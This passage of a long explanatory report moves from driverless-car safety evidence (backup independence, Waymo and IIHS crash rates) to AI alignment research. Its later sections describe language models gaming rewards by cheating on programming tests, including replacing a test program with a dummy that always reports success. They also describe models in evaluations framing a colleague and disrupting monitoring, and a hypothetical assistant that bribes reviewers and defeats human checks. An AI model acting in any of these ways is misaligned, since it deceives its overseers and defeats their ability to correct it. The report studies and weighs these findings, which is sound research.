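Stopping altogether works best where a stopped system is safe. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes Swedish railway signals run by two separately written programs. If the programs disagree, the signals turn red. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs disconnects the system that controls the slats and flaps, because the crew can land without it. A car is not safe stopped in a freeway lane, and it may need working perception to find the shoulder.

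Remote assistance adds human judgement, but it usually depends on the car detecting that it needs help. The person assisting can also misread the scene, as happened with a school bus in Austin, and a power cut can produce more requests than the staff can answer.

### Backups that fail together

The benefit of a backup depends on how often it fails at the same time as the main system. Engineers once hoped to make failures independent by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether radar readings showed a missile threat. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases.

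Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed together. Some programmers had made the same geometry mistake, handling only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

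Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped, since single programs failed 387 times per million cases on average and groups of three failed 131 times. With independent failures, a group of three would have failed less than once per million cases. A backup is therefore worth having, but engineers can't estimate the combined failure rate by multiplying the individual rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

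Learned models can share even more of their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

For a car, this favours backups that work differently over extra copies of the same kind of model. Three camera networks trained on similar images may all miss the same pedestrian. A lidar checker that measures free space is less likely to fail for the same reason, though engineers still have to look for shared causes, such as a common power supply. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers deliberately search for such causes rather than relying on chance to make backups different.

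### Safety as continual control

Dietterich says that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. Following Leveson's later work, he treats safety as a control problem that continues after deployment. A thermostat measures the temperature and corrects it when the weather changes. In the same way, the people who build, run and regulate a system have to measure its safety and restore it when something disturbs it, such as a new situation or a budget cut.

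Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before anyone is hurt. An imperfect novelty detector is much more useful for this purpose than for triggering emergency braking, because engineers can study a sample of its alarms without stopping any cars.

Some near misses don't show up in simple measurements. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian jumps out of its way. The car measures a gap of more than 2 metres and detects no problem. Dietterich proposes that the system also work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved, but describes this as an unstudied problem.

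When the measurements reveal a new hazard, engineers have to find which component contributed to it and change the design, which could mean retraining a model or redesigning the whole system. Dietterich argues that the design is therefore never finished, and that a company should keep its design tools and process ready for the next change. These changes can stop a new kind of failure from recurring, but the first people to encounter it still depend on the car's speed, brakes and independent checkers for protection.

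## What driverless fleet crash records show

The best evidence for operating envelopes comes from driverless cars that stay inside them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82 percent fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These results would be very unlikely if inputs new to the model often led to serious harm.

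### From rates to crashes

Waymo publishes crash rates per million miles. For serious injury or death, the human rate is 0.21, so human drivers would have had about

0.21 × 271.3 ≈ 57 crashes

Waymo's rate was 94.8 percent lower, which leaves about 3. The table does the same for the other main outcomes.

| Outcome | Human rate | Waymo's rate | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
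|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | about 57 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | about 437 | about 79 |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | about 1,023 | about 182 |

Three crashes is a small number, so chance could have affected it. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of 3 is 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the true reduction between about 85 and 99 percent if the estimated human rate is right. Even if the true human rate were only a third of the estimate, human drivers would have had 19 such crashes, and Waymo's 3 would still be 84 percent fewer.

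The improvement varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The figures are 72 and 2 for injury crashes involving only one vehicle, and 93 and 7 for those involving pedestrians. Rear-end crashes, which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, had the smallest reduction, from 169 to 88.

### Where the human rates come from

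Waymo takes the human crash rates from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo gives most weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages.

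The comparison uses the number of vehicles involved in crashes, rather than the number of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company reports every crash that involves one of its cars, so the fair human figure is one per 100 miles. Using one per 200 would make the company's cars look twice as dangerous relative to human drivers.

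People also fail to report many crashes to the police. For the any-injury rate, Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from police records, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. The serious-injury and airbag figures do not include this correction.

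Waymo did this analysis of its own cars, but other people can check much of it. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and Waymo publishes its mileage and the list of crashes it counted. It has also published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. In Waymo (2026), the company's announcement of its previous results, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute says the consistency of the results across cities supports the conclusions.

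The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. It is therefore no evidence that the cars were safe on freeways before California barred them in November 2026. Crash records also omit harmless mistakes, such as driving into an empty closed lane and out again.

### Evidence from other researchers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own crash count in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started with the reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, then merged duplicates and removed incidents that were not crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. This left 736 crashes.

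Many of these crashes were trivial, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars. The judgments were subjective, but police had been involved in 68 percent of the "yes" cases and 16 percent of the "no" cases.

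| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The overall human rate in the last row depends on how human driving is split across the areas, and Waymo's mileage is split differently. This makes almost no difference to the comparison. Applying each area's human rate to Waymo's mileage there gives about 192 expected crashes, and Waymo's 64 is 67 percent fewer. The Austin result is based on two crashes, so it shows very little.

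The size of the benefit is least certain in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the benchmark in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo gives most weight to the busy districts it serves, while the IIHS figure covers a region that includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's approach better matches where its cars drive, but it relies on more modelling. Both analyses find a large reduction in injury crashes, 90 percent in Waymo's and about 76 percent in the IIHS study, although the IIHS result is based on only five crashes.

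*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, other people made nine claims for property damage and two for injury. These were 88 and 92 percent fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police, so they avoid the main weakness of crash records. But the study isn't independent of Waymo, and its injury figures are based on only two claims.

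*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so can include every operator. Jang used a language model to sort companies' crash descriptions into the federal categories, then compared 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported ones. The share of driverless crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

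The mix of crash types fits the pattern in Waymo's rates, but it can't show that driverless cars crash less often. There is also a problem with the crash descriptions, which the companies write themselves. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model, using only the descriptions, identified this in 7. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end comparison.

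About half of the driverless cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure, as both Jang and Teoh et al. warn. In Jang's comparison, 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66 percent of those with human drivers. When someone was in the driverless car, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about two fifths of the gap. Empty cars can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off airbags also fell by 82 percent.

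### Cruise and the other operators

Waymo has had good results, but other companies with approved envelopes may not. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged the person. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month and later accepted a consent order from NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully.

Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, nearly all in 2023, but couldn't calculate a crash rate because they didn't have Cruise's mileage. For 41 crashes to match the human rate in the San Francisco region, where most of them happened, Cruise would have needed to drive about 17 million driverless miles. Waymo had driven only about 10 million by the end of 2023, with 17 police-reportable crashes. Cruise may have been worse than human drivers, but outsiders can't confirm this. The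 regional rate may also be too low a benchmark for the dense streets where robotaxis work.

The researchers judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 22 percent of its crashes, compared with 16 percent for Waymo. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Only Waymo published enough mileage for the IIHS study to calculate a crash rate. Jang's rear-end result was similar without the dominant operator. The remaining operators' vehicles rear-ended others 14 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, but the plausible range was 0 to 45. Waymo is therefore the only company whose public record can support a strong claim about crash rates.

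### What mileage can prove

The rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on a model's error rate at about 3/n after n tests without an error, also applies to miles driven without a crash. If a certain kind of crash happens at random at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n. If a fleet has no such crashes in 10 million miles, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below 0.3 per million miles. A clean record over a short distance proves little. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have had about a 30 percent chance of having none.

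Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to deaths in 2016. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need

3 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that it was no worse. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week and would cover the distance in about 16 months.

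That is the minimum distance, and more precise claims require far more. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the count. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet were 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test would need about 5 billion miles to have even a 50 percent chance of showing it. But 271 million miles is enough to establish Waymo's apparent advantage in serious-injury crashes, because those crashes are much more common than deaths and the advantage is far larger than 20 percent.

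### Fatal crashes

Waymo's cars have now been involved in fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area describes a wreck in San Francisco in early 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car; Uber's fatal crash in 2018 involved a car with a safety driver. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

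Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. But its serious-injury category includes deaths and contains about three crashes, so the five areas had at least one fatal crash (the one in San Francisco) and at most about three by June 2026.

In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash rather than each death. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 6 involvements over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The table extends the rule of three to small counts.

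| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

With one fatal crash, Waymo's rate would be significantly below the human rate of 2.2. With two or three, it would still be lower, but not significantly. The human rate also comes from wider areas and earlier years, which adds uncertainty to such a close result.

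Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many fatal mistakes that people make. The test doesn't cover fatal mistakes that only a driverless car would make, because every simulation is based on a crash between human drivers.

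### What a low crash rate says about novelty

A low crash rate could mean that the cars rarely meet inputs that are new to the model, or that such inputs rarely lead to a crash. Waymo's rate is about one serious crash per 100 million miles. Suppose new inputs caused every serious crash. The cars could meet a new input every 1,000 miles and have a serious crash on one in 100,000 of them, or meet one every million miles and have a serious crash on one in 100. Both give the same crash rate, so nobody can work out from crash statistics how often the cars meet new inputs.

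The two cases call for different precautions. In the first case, the car's safety depends heavily on whatever keeps new inputs from causing crashes, such as the model's ability to generalize, a cautious speed, a second sensor or another driver who brakes in time. If a change in operations weakened these protections, the crash rate could rise enormously. In the second, new inputs could never cause more than one crash per million miles, even if every protection failed.

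The crash record reflects the combined effect of all these protections, along with maps, monitors and remote workers. Waymo says remote help is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, a remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. Passengers have good reason to care only about the combined result, but an engineer who wants to reuse the camera model in a different car can't assume that car will have the same crash rate.

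The envelope probably also helps keep crash rates low. Waymo chose where to drive and expanded in stages, and its crash rates stayed low as it added airports and new cities. But Waymo doesn't run the same cars outside their envelope, so the record can't show how many crashes the envelope prevented.

### Software updates and new cities

A fleet's mileage is spread across many versions of its software. Jang's insurance paper describes each release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer covers. Waymo pools all its driverless miles because splitting them by version would leave too few for firm conclusions.

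If one release covers 24 million miles in six weeks without a serious-injury crash, the rule of three implies that its true rate is probably below 0.125 per million miles. That upper limit is only 40 percent below the human rate. For fatal crashes, the same mileage without one would be consistent with a rate nearly six times the human rate. Miles driven on earlier releases are also evidence, because a new release usually keeps much of the old software and Waymo tests it before use. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar the releases are, which can't be determined from a crash total.

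Insurers face the same problem with cities. They often estimate a city's risk as a weighted average:

Z × (the city's own crash rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average for all cities)

Z, the weight given to a city's own record, rises towards 1 as that record grows. Jang calculated it from 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas over about 116 million miles and got values between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of each city's estimate came from the wider average. There is even less evidence for a single software version in a single city.

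Jang also tried to predict the risk in new cities by measuring how closely their roads, land use and traffic resemble those of cities where Waymo already drives. This tests whether similar operating domains carry similar risks for the same software. Jang calculated that a fleet would need to operate in about twelve cities before the data could show that this method predicts better than simpler ones.

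### Failures shared across the fleet

The usual calculations treat crashes as independent events. That is reasonable for thousands of human drivers, but less reasonable for cars that run the same software, like the two Waymos that hit the same towed pickup.

Suppose the software has a hidden fault that some unusual event triggers once in a billion fleet miles, causing 50 serious crashes in one day. The fleet would have a 76 percent chance of driving 271 million miles without triggering it. The fault would add an average of 0.05 serious crashes per million miles, raising Waymo's true rate from about 0.01 to 0.06. The published rate would be about one-sixth of the true rate, and its margin of error would not reflect the difference.

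Even so, the cars in this example are much safer than human drivers on average, since 0.06 is less than a third of the human rate of 0.21. To cancel that advantage, the fault would have to cause about 200 serious crashes each time, or occur correspondingly more often. A company could keep the number well below that if it notices the problem after the first few crashes and can stop its fleet quickly.

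### Human drivers also meet novelty

People also drive into unfamiliar situations, with no operating envelope and no proof that they will cope. Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenging situations that people face, because its crash rates are so much lower. The company equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, which is less than 900,000 miles per lifetime. A situation that a person meets once in a lifetime would therefore occur in Waymo's fleet four or five times a week. Engineers can use each occurrence to improve every car, whereas a person who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving.

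The lower crash rate is a strong reason to allow the cars on the road. It is weaker evidence that they handle novelty better than people do, because many human crashes have familiar causes. Kalra and Paddock cite figures linking alcohol to 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction to 10 percent and fatigue to 2.5 percent. A driverless car avoids these causes, so it could have far fewer crashes than the average driver even if it were worse at interpreting a strange scene. Consistent with this, Waymo's largest reductions are in single-vehicle and intersection crashes, where constant attention should help most.

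Teoh and colleagues likewise note that having fewer crashes than people doesn't make a driverless service "safe", because the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo has compared its software in simulation with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Its published comparison also has no human rate for entering closed lanes or misreading an officer's signals, so the claim that people do worse in these situations remains untested.

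## Whether the argument extends to the goals of advanced AI

A passenger chooses a robotaxi's destination, and the car's learned parts mostly work out what is around it and what will happen next. An AI system that carries out open-ended tasks may also learn from its training what to aim for. Some researchers therefore extend the argument about envelopes from what a system perceives to what it pursues:

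1. Limiting the conditions in which a system runs does not limit how often it meets inputs that are new to the model.
2. Training data can leave a system's goal undetermined, as they can leave undetermined how it recognises a closed lane.
3. Good conduct in tested conditions therefore does not settle what the system will pursue in other conditions.

The evidence from image models supports the first premise, but the second needs separate evidence. The conclusion matters most if a system with the wrong goal is still good at pursuing that goal.

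### Losing competence or pursuing the wrong goal

Suppose a delivery robot encounters snow for the first time. It may spin on the spot, which is a loss of competence. Or it may cross the snow skilfully but deliver the parcel to the wrong house. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralization.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it for reinforcement learning, where researchers call the program an agent and its score a reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent gets little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to seek something else. To make "appears" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that a goal-seeking agent produced it, and the other is that a device with fixed reactions did. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if reward is low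 and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

They checked this on paths they had generated in a grid maze. When the path led efficiently to the goal's former location, it was millions of times as likely under the goal-seeking explanation as under the device explanation. When the path mostly wandered at random, the device explanation was about 14 times as probable as the goal-seeking one. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers usually have to judge by watching what the system does.

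*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to any learned model, provided the model is still capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well. Neither definition requires the model to have desires or to represent a goal internally. The earlier *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) describes a more specific possibility, in which training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective different from the one its developers trained it on. The experiments by Langosco and colleagues don't test for such an internal search.

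### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was at the right end of every training level, next to a wall.

The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. The reward was correct, since the agent had received it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was probably easier to learn. An envelope that allowed "any CoinRun level" would have included all the test levels.

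Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and doing so in more levels improved it further. This remedy is easy for anyone who already suspects that position matters.

Counting the coins an agent collects is a poor way to find out what it pursues. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the changed levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, and the standard agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. The paper also describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without any information about reward there. It turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

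To test whether the agent had learned to go right or to head for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Their training method also produces a second network, which estimates how much reward to expect. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. So the two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin.

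In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Whether that is an error depends on whether the developers cared about colour or shape, and nothing in the training data indicated which.

### Competence can make an error worse

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept collecting penalties, even though it received its past rewards as an input. It scored far worse than an agent acting at random. When they turned its view upside down, it only got stuck, which lowered its score much less.

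A change in duration alone can put an agent in an unfamiliar situation. In a simple game, agents collected apples for reward and picked up shields against monsters. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have collected apples. Agents that trained on games of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved correctly.

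The same thing can happen in a language model without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer requested each value before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher responded "What's 6?"

Many of these examples were designed to produce the failure, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so they show that it can happen but not how often.

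### Language models that game their rewards

Recent evidence comes mostly from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its developers calculate the reward. The reward is wrong in these cases, so learning to cheat is not goal misgeneralization. But a model that learns to cheat on programming tests and then behaves badly in unrelated situations is generalizing in a way that nobody rewarded. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses it alongside goal misgeneralization.

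In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B a set of 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then scored them on ten measures of misconduct in other settings. In one scenario, the model works as a trading assistant and can get its own programme expanded by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

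Misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but their misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that never cheated. This is the best evidence here for the second premise, because the models that cheated with and without those instructions did much the same thing in training and earned reward for it, yet behaved differently elsewhere.

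Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, the model's answers favored reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and only the actual division gives a gap this large. The model's answers about cheating poorly predicted how it would generalize. The experiment used one model and one set of problems, and larger or better-designed sets of documents might work.

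Other teams have found less spread from cheating to wider misconduct. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Some models learned about the cheats from their instructions and others from artificial documents. The models learned to cheat quite consistently, but their wider misconduct was inconsistent. The table shows some of the worst runs.

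| Model and source of the cheats | Overall misconduct | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, instructions | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, instructions | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |

The two Olmo 7B runs differed only in the random seed, yet one framed the colleague far more often than the other. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, showed very little increase in misconduct when the instructions described cheats.

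The strongest counterexample is in Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wide variety of programming tasks and let the models discover the cheats themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and learned to replace a program that the tests relied on with a dummy that always reported success. But both models scored about zero on evaluations of wider misconduct, apart from one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition. Both models do become broadly misaligned when trained directly on examples of bad behaviour, so they aren't immune to it.

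Whether cheating spreads therefore seems to depend on the model, the instructions and the training method, and nobody can yet predict it well. Model size doesn't predict it reliably. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, 2026) trained 11 models with simulated users, half of whom rewarded the model for telling them what they wanted to hear. One model encouraged an approval-seeking user to take up smoking to stay thin, but steered a cautious user towards healthier ways to handle stress. Larger models exploited approval-seeking users less when acting as a life coach (a correlation of −0.84 with size) and more when acting as a general adviser (+0.81). Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would exploit users.

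### The case for the analogy

Running right is a shortcut, as is relying on a roadworks truck to tell that a lane is closed. Langosco and colleagues make the same connection, citing the work on underspecified image and medical models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar case in language models, where the right answer to every training question was option A. The training labels were correct, but the model learned to pursue the answer's position.

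Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simplified model that chooses among several fixed patterns of behaviour. Let w_i be the probability of choosing pattern i, r* the highest average training reward of any pattern, and r̄ the model's current average. Training suppresses every pattern that earns less than r*. If patterns i and j both earn r*, the logarithm of w_i/w_j changes at a rate of

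(w_i − w_j)(r* − r̄)

The pattern that starts out more common therefore pulls further ahead until the average reaches r*. The formula does not include what either pattern does outside training, so a harmful pattern can end up ahead if it was more common at the start.

### Where goals differ from images

The training data may be consistent with several goals, but that doesn't make a bad one likely. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make this objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), where they reject the argument that advanced AI will probably scheme against its developers because so many different goals would lead it to do so. This argument depends on the assumption that the possible goals are about equally likely, and Belrose says it fails if that assumption is invalid. The objection is a good one, because far more functions fit a set of training images but fail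 on new ones than fit both, yet trained networks usually classify new images correctly. Training favours some solutions over others, and counting the possible solutions doesn't show which ones it favours.

Broad pretraining may favour the intended goals. The CoinRun agent started with no knowledge of coins or why anyone would want one, whereas a language model has learned from a great deal of text what people want and what they mean by their requests. Training on a wide range of web images similarly helped later classifiers. But pretraining can also teach harmful associations. Jose and Stastny suspect that it teaches models to associate reward hacking with general misconduct, which would explain why their model's behaviour spread and why a few words in the instructions could stop it.

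Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that nobody has observed models scheming to take over the world, and asks why they would suddenly start. This is reasonable evidence about the models and situations people had observed, but much weaker evidence about the more capable models with more authority that the extended argument concerns. Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, says in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but doesn't think this settles the matter. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, is more hopeful, but told Transformer in *No, alignment isn’t solved* that the problem being solvable doesn't mean it has been solved yet.

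A more direct challenge is that AI errors may be too scattered to amount to a goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same task many times and dividing the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. If a model consistently pursued a wrong goal, its errors would look like bias.

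In tests on science questions, programming and safety, the share of error due to variance grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

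This is real evidence against a simple extension of the argument, but it comes from measuring the typical mix of errors that 2025 models make on tasks with known targets. If 999 of a model's 1,000 errors were random and the other came from a coherent plan that appears only in unusual conditions, the errors as a whole would look like variance. Similarly, the CoinRun agent would have shown no sign of its wrong goal on the training levels, where running right was correct.

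Counts of misread images can show that training leaves room for unexpected behaviour, but a model's error rate on lane closures can't be used to predict what another system would do with a company's bank account. A highly skilled system can also have a blind spot, as KataGo's losses showed.

### Why a low average reassures less

Driverless fleets can have a good average record despite their errors because other protections usually prevent a crash. This requires the errors to be largely unrelated to the opportunities for harm.

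Suppose an AI system could do serious damage only by taking ten particular wrong steps in a row. If each step goes wrong independently 1 percent of the time, the chance of all ten is

0.01^10 = 10^−20

Now suppose a second system almost never errs, but in one task in a million it pursues a goal that those ten steps would serve, and it can carry them out. Its chance of causing damage is 10^−6, 100 trillion times the first system's, yet it would look far better in almost any test. Human checks between steps also help less if the system chooses its steps to get past them.

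Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical programming assistant that has learned to get people to click "merge", the button that accepts its code. For a long time, the best way to do that is to write good code. A more capable version finds that it can steal money and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues think it quite implausible that events would unfold exactly like this, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

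Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued in 2018 that powerful systems need a guarantee about their worst behaviour, not just good average performance on the training distribution. He separates benign failures, in which a confused system performs badly, from malign ones, in which it applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. He thinks it is probably impossible to eliminate every benign failure, but that it might be possible to eliminate the malign ones.

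Searching for malign failures and training against them would help, but the search may slow down quickly. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, in which case a year of searching would find about 24 failures and a thousand years only about ten more. Trying to prove that a model has no malign failures runs into the problem that stopped engineers from proving a pedestrian detector correct, because nobody can write a formula for harmful intent. Christiano sees more hope in examining how the model works internally. A model needs competence to fail malignly, and the parts that supply that competence must have been useful in training, so researchers might find them by studying the model on ordinary training data.

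### Situations that tests cannot reproduce

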